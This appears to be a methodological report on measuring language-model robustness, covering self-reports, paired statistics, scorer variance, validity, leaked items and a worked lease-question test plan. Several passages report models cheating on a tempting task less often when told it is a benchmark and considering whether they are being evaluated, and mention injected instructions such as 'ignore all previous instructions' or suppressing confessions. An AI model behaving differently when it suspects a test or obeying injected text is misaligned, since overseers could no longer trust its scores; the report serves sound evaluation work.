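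Confidence reports at the end of a task can also help detect failures. At the end of the web research tasks, Li and colleagues flagged every attempt with confidence below 90% as a failure. This rule caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the attempts it flagged had failed. The same rule applied halfway through was barely better than flagging every attempt. Restarting attempts that ended with low confidence also produced more correct answers than interrupting the agent midway, for a similar number of steps.

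A developer with access to a model's activations may be able to correct its self-reports. Miao and Ungar estimated a model's accuracy from its activations and then adjusted other activations to make its stated confidence match the estimate, which made that confidence four to seven times better calibrated. But the developer could use the estimate directly, and then the model's statement would add nothing.

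Another approach is to train a model to confess, after finishing a task, if it broke an instruction or took a shortcut. Confessing should be easier than forecasting because the event has already happened and the record of the work is in the context. Testers still need to check confessions against cases where they know what happened, measuring both the share of real faults confessed and the share of clean runs with a false confession.

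The fine-tuning results suggest checking whether training a model to confess changes how often it commits the faults, and whether its confessions cover only the kinds of fault in the training examples. An attacker who controls part of the context could also instruct the model not to confess, so a confession meant to reveal prompt injection needs testing on successful injections, including ones that try to suppress it.

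### The test a self-report must pass

To be useful as evidence of robustness, a self-report must predict behaviour in new contexts better than the information a tester already has. For a forecast, the tester could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a range of contexts, such as leases hidden behind 50, 100 or 300 pages of other leases, some of them similar and some not.
2. Before running them, ask the model in a fresh context to predict its paired drop for each, using at least two wordings with the same meaning.
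3. Ask the same questions about AI models in general, and have another model predict the drops from the same information.
4. Run the baseline and stressed conditions, with enough repeats to estimate the noise ceiling.
5. Compare how well each set of predictions matches the measured drops, both in their order and in their size.

If the model's predictions are no better than those of other models, the tester could ask any capable model instead. If they are better under only one wording, the tester should use that wording and confirm the result on contexts not used to choose it.

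When a model reports on an answer it has already given, the tester has to check whether the report finds failures that a simple rule or an outside judge would miss, and how many correct answers it wrongly flags. Whether the report comes before or after the answer, the result holds only for the model version and kind of context tested, because further training can change the behaviour, the report or both.

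## Which test designs give repeatable and valid scores?

Checking a self-report against measured behaviour is useful only if the measurement is sound. A score is reliable if it stays much the same when the test is repeated, and valid if it reflects what the test is meant to measure. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, Verma's model would score near zero on school mathematics every time with replies limited to eight tokens, even if it was good at mathematics.

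*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) applies two kinds of reliability from psychology to language models. Repeat-run reliability is how stable a score is when the tester repeats the same test on the same model. Reliability across equivalent wordings is how consistent a score is when the prompts change but their meaning doesn't. A model's scores can be reliable in the first sense but not the second. In one experiment that Lin describes, changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of GPT models' preferences in moral dilemmas.

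Repeat runs measure a judge's consistency only if the judge generates a new response each time. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had nine model judges score the same replies three times, and at first 99.8% of the repeats were identical, character for character. The service that passed requests to the models had stored each first response and was sending it again. Anand noticed only because the log recorded an identifier for each response; otherwise, the judges would have looked almost perfectly consistent.

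### Comparing the same items in both conditions

In the invented example from the start, a model answered 200 questions in a plain context and again in a long one. It lost 24 correct answers and gained 6, so its score dropped by 9 percentage points. The standard error of this drop, roughly how much it would typically change if the tester drew a different 200 questions, depends on how the tester analyses the results.

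A paired analysis uses the change on each item:

paired standard error = √[((lost + gained) / n − ((lost − gained) / n)²) / n] = √[(0.15 − 0.0081) / 200] = 2.7 points

Treating the two conditions as separate samples ignores the fact that the questions were the same:

unpaired standard error = √[(B × (1 − B) + S × (1 − S)) / n] = √[(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.81 × 0.19) / 200] = 3.5 points

Asking the same questions in both conditions gives a more precise estimate of the drop, because hard questions tend to be hard in both conditions and subtracting one result from the other removes that shared difficulty. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 3.8 to 14.2 points with this pairing and from 2.2 to 15.8 without it. Using different questions in each condition would take about 344 questions per condition to reach the same precision as pairing.

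The 30 changed items are also enough to run McNemar's test, a simple significance test. If the long context made no difference, each change would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would then occur about 0.14% of the time (p = 0.0014).

These formulas assume that the items are independent, which they aren't if several questions come from one document. Suppose a test has 400 questions, five on each of 80 leases, and the results for questions on the same lease correlate at 0.2. The test is then about as informative as 222 independent questions.

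### When a test makes many comparisons

Robustness tests can involve many comparisons, because a tester can vary the context length, answer position, distractor type and model. If none of 20 independent comparisons involves a real effect, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. The drop in the example is still significant with 20 comparisons, where the threshold is 0.0025, but not with 50, where it is 0.001. Holm's method is never stricter than Bonferroni's and is often less strict. For 20 comparisons, it sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Either method works only if the tester counts every comparison made, including those not reported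 in any table.

Choosing the best of many results has the same effect. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) discusses a case in which 27 private variants of Llama 4 were tested on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes, and only the top score was published. If all 27 were equally good, the top score would still be about two standard errors above the true value on average.

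Few papers report enough for readers to judge whether a score is repeatable. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Anand checked 628 papers and found that fewer than a quarter stated whether the evaluation was run more than once.

### Errors that more items do not reduce

An ordinary confidence interval treats the questions as the only source of chance. But the tester also chose one wording of the prompt, one judge and one temperature setting, and other reasonable choices would have given other scores. Messing's April 2026 paper adds these sources of variation together. A shortened version of the formula is:

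variance of average score = item variance / N + wording variance / V + judge variance / M + run variance / (N × V × M × R)

N is the number of items, V the number of wordings, M the number of judges and R the number of runs of each combination. The full formula also covers temperature and interactions, such as a judge being strict on particular items. Adding items shrinks the first and last terms but not the wording and judge terms, because those don't contain N.

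As comparisons are added, an ordinary confidence interval narrows around the result for one wording and one judge. Messing simulated this with 4,676 Chatbot Arena comparisons, each scored by three model judges using five wordings. His target was the average over all 15 combinations of judge and wording. Ordinary 95% intervals based on a single combination had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time.

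To see how this affects a budget, suppose that a model is right on 80% of items, so the item variance is 0.16. Scores vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points and between judges with one of 4 points. The tester can afford 1,800 judgements. Leaving out interactions and run-to-run noise, the standard errors in points are:

| Items | Wordings | Judges | Counting items only | Counting everything |
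|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| 200 | 3 | 3 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 72 | 5 | 5 | 4.7 | 5.2 |

The design in the top row has the most items, but a 95% interval based only on the number of items would contain the true average about 28% of the time. The bottom row has too few items. The best split among items, wordings and judges depends on the variances, which a tester can estimate from a small pilot that runs every combination of a few of each.

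The share of variance from each source differs greatly between tests. Messing had three models judge the safety of 141 responses. Differences between the judges, including their disagreements over particular items and wordings, accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score, while wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, which uses an answer key instead of a judge, the items accounted for about 80%. Temperature contributed little on either test. On the safety test, using three wordings and three judges cut the standard error by 49% but took nine times as many judgments. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats cut it by only a further 5% and took 120 times as many judgments as the original design.

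Repeating identical runs is often the worst way to use a limited number of model calls. On MMLU, asking each question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same number of calls on new items and wordings. Some repeats are still necessary to measure run-to-run noise. A tester can also stop collecting data early where the estimate is already precise, and optstop, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, automates this. Stopping at a chosen precision is fairly safe, but stopping as soon as a result becomes statistically significant produces false positives.

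Pairing also reduces the effects of wording and judges, because most of a judge's strictness cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other. As with comparisons between systems, this works only if the judge's error rates are the same in both conditions. If they differ, perhaps because replies in the long context are wordier, adding items will make a false drop look more certain.

Anand derives a limit of this kind for comparisons between systems:

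highest reliability with one judge = variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance from judges favouring different systems)

On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, this limit was 0.798 with six current judges, just below the conventional standard of 0.8. It fell to 0.600 when the panel also included a weak judge, an old one and a duplicate of another judge reached through a different provider. Adding more items cannot raise the limit. It rose to 0.986 when judges chose the better of two replies instead of giving ratings. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first, so testers who use this method should show each pair in both orders.

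### Is sensitivity to wording a fault of the scoring?

*Brittlebench* measures how much of a model's variation comes from wording. Its method alters each question in ways that keep the answer the same, such as adding typos or paraphrasing, and then splits the variance in correctness:

total variance = variance between items + average variance within an item across versions

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 items right in every version, 10 wrong in every version and 20 right in half the versions. Its accuracy is 80%, so the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Only the last 20 items have results that vary between versions, which contributes 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 31% of the total. *Brittlebench* found that this share was as high as half for some real models, but it ran each version only once, so its figure includes ordinary variation between runs.

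In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (September 2025) argued that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when the scorer compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. When a model judge instead read the replies and compared them with the right answer, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5.

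On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's, so the judge wasn't essential. A smaller example from Messing supports the same explanation. Four wordings of the MMLU prompt gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies were too long and got cut off. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised prompt wording's share of the variance to 70%.

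The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. *Brittlebench* also found that paraphrases did little harm to most models. Paraphrases lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 0.4 points, while word-level edits such as typos lowered it by 6.5. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, was an exception, losing 5.7 points to paraphrases. Hua and colleagues did not test typos, and their models were small or are now old.

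Hua and colleagues' human labels also show that correctness on individual questions can vary even when the average score is stable. People marked replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions, which they count as evidence of robustness, but it changed under at least one template for the other 27%.

### Evidence that a test measures robustness

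Lin cites a demanding definition of validity, under which a test is valid only if the property exists in the system and changes in the property cause changes in the score. A tester can partly check this using models with known weaknesses. A good test of long-context robustness should give a lower score to a model after it is fine-tuned to ignore the middle of its context, but almost the same score to a model made worse only at formatting.

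Many benchmarks would probably fail the formatting check. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least some of their scoring, and 21.1% required structured output, which can itself be difficult for a model. These percentages are approximate, because when two experts coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately well. Bean and colleagues recommend testing formatting separately or allowing retries.

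The choice of items can also undermine validity. About 39% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever data was easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam doesn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. A test built from short, tidy leases would have the same weakness if the firm's real files were scanned and full of amendments.

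One of the review's authors has tried to put numbers on validity. In a master's thesis that appeared online in February 2026, Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looks for a few underlying abilities that explain scores on many benchmarks. Psychologists do this with latent factor models, which infer hidden traits from the correlations between test scores. With language models, the main trait they find is mostly a stand-in for size, because larger models do better at nearly everything. Computer scientists predict scores from size and a few combined benchmark scores, but their method ignores measurement error and so fits noise. Kearns combines the two:

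ability = part predicted by model size + part that size does not explain

benchmark score = weight × ability + measurement error

This model, when fitted to results from a public leaderboard, described the data more simply than the factor models did and predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than the size-based method did.

Kearns studied general reasoning and knowledge, but model size could also explain a correlation between two tests of long-context robustness. A correlation between their paired drops among models of similar size and baseline accuracy would be more convincing evidence of a shared ability. Researchers infer such abilities by interpreting patterns in scores, so whether the abilities deserve their names is still a matter of judgement.

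### Leaked items

Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, so models are more likely to have seen the items in training.

Leakage can make a model look more robust as well as more capable. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 40% of the items and gives them regardless of what else is in the context. If the stress lowers accuracy on the remaining items by 20 points, the test will show a drop of only 12. Leakage can also make a model look less robust. If the model recognises a famous question on its own but not when 300 pages surround it, the resulting drop in score will look like a loss of reading ability.

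The usual remedy is to generate new items or, for realistic tests, to use documents written after the model's training ended. All models and conditions in a comparison should be tested on the same set, since one random set may be harder than another.

Comparing scores on old and fresh items also gives a rough measure of leakage, but only if the two sets are equally difficult. A tester can check this by running both sets on a model whose training ended before the old set was published. If that model scores the same on both and a newer model does much better on the old set, leakage is the likely reason. Since developers can still train on similar items, a tester should also keep some types of task private.

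### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if the context suggests that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as a system's ability to recognise a test, and evaluation invariance as how much its behaviour stays the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Without evaluation invariance, a robustness score is not evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

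Models' awareness of being evaluated is now common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) described how several properties that let people oversee models are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a figure from the report cited by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

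That figure doesn't mean that suspicion changed the model's behaviour in 96% of runs. To get closer to measuring that effect, Anthropic had a judge model rate evidence from Mythos 5.2's internal activations. The judge connected awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, this doesn't show whether that awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

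Researchers can measure how a clue that a task is a test affects a model's behaviour by running the task with and without the clue. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) used a task designed to tempt models into cheating, and added a line to the prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line may also have acted as a hint to behave well, so the result doesn't show what the model does when it becomes suspicious by itself.

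A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a particular problem for a paired test if one condition looks more artificial than the other. An email that orders the model to ignore all previous instructions looks much more like a test than an ordinary email does. The model may then be unusually careful in the stressed condition, in which case the paired drop will understate the risk. Testers can reduce the difference by using realistic documents and adding an equally odd but harmless sentence to the baseline. Checking that the model never mentions a test doesn't rule out suspicion, because its output may leave out things that affect its answer.

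### A worked test plan

Suppose a property firm wants to use a model to answer questions about leases. Its files are often long, the other party may have written part of them, and some contain conflicting clauses. The firm wants to know how much accuracy one version of the model, with fixed settings, will lose on files like these.

**Items.** The firm writes 400 questions, one for each of 400 recent leases, after changing the names and figures. It marks the clause that contains each answer and keeps that clause intact in every version. It can choose the number of items from the precision it needs:

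items needed ≈ share of items expected to change × (1.96 / margin of error)²

If 15% of the answers change and the firm wants a margin of 4 points, it needs 0.15 × (1.96 / 0.04)², or about 360 items. The other 40 items allow for faulty questions. A margin of 2 points would require about 1,440 items.

**Conditions and controls.** Each question appears in seven versions:

| Version | Added to the lease | A reply passes if it |
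|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | Gives the right answer |
| Length | 100,000 tokens of unrelated prose | Gives the right answer |
| Length with distractors | 100,000 tokens of other leases | Gives the right answer |
| Attack | An instruction to report a different figure | Gives the right answer |
| Attack control | A harmless sentence of the same length in the same place | Gives the right answer |
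| Contradiction | A clause that conflicts with the marked one | Reports the conflict and gives both figures |
| Contradiction control | A clause that repeats the marked one in other words | Gives the right answer and reports no conflict |

In the two long versions, the lease comes at the start, middle and end equally often. Each of the two conflicting clauses comes first in half the items. If the firm also wants to test conflicting instructions, it should swap their order and the type of message each appears in. For a product that holds long conversations, the test also needs a version with the question late in a chat, along with repeats in fresh contexts to show ordinary variation.

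**Runs.** A pilot with 30 items, all seven versions, three wordings and two runs takes 1,260 replies. It shows whether the reply limit is long enough, how many answers change and where most of the variance comes from. The main test then uses three wordings with one run each, for 8,400 replies. For 100 randomly chosen items, the firm runs one wording twice more in every version, which adds 1,400 replies. The long versions add about 280 million tokens of text in the main test, so they account for most of the cost. If the pilot shows that wording hardly matters, the firm can drop one wording and save about a quarter of the cost.

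The fixed instruction tests only one attack, so the firm also runs an adaptive search on 50 of the leases, with up to 100 attempts on each. It reports the share of leases on which the search succeeded within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The firm also runs the same search on an undefended model that is known to be vulnerable, to confirm that the search can find failures.

A program can check most figures and dates, but deciding whether a reply reports a conflict requires a model judge. To check the judge, two people label 100 random replies from each contradiction version without seeing the judge's verdicts. The firm then calculates the judge's error rates for each version and, if they differ, corrects the scores with the judge-error formula.

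To check whether the model's suspicion of being tested affects its scores, the firm reruns the attack version and its control for 100 items, with an added line saying that the task is a test. A large change in the score drop from control to attack would mean that the main result depends on this suspicion.

**Analysis.** Before the test, the firm names three main results:

- the paired drop from the baseline to the version with other leases;
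- the paired drop from the attack control to the attack;
- the share of leases on which the model passes both the contradiction version and its control.

For each drop, the analysis averages each item's scores over the three wordings within each version, then subtracts one version's average from the other's. The standard error is the standard deviation of the 400 differences divided by √400. To allow for three main results, the analysis uses 98.3% intervals instead of 95%, which widens a margin of 3.8 points to 4.6. Three wordings are too few to estimate the variation between wordings well, so the analysis also reports each drop separately for each wording. All other comparisons are exploratory and need a new test to confirm them.

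If accuracy falls with other leases but not with unrelated prose of the same length, the firm should start by filtering out similar documents.

**What to report.** A reader needs enough detail to repeat the test and to disagree with its conclusions:

- the model version, dates, reasoning effort, reply limit and full prompts;
- the score in every version, with losses, gains and intervals for each paired drop;
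- the variation between wordings and between repeat runs;
- the number of refused, cut-off and unreadable replies, and how the firm scored them;
- the judge's error rates in each version;
- the search method, the number of attempts allowed and the result on the vulnerable model;
- every comparison made, including those that showed no effect.

Once the model is in use, the firm can check whether the test plan is valid. Staff check a random sample of the model's answers on real files, noting each file's length and whether it contained a conflict. If the model makes many more errors on long real files than the test predicted, the invented leases were probably too tidy, and the firm should replace them with harder ones before using the test to choose another model.
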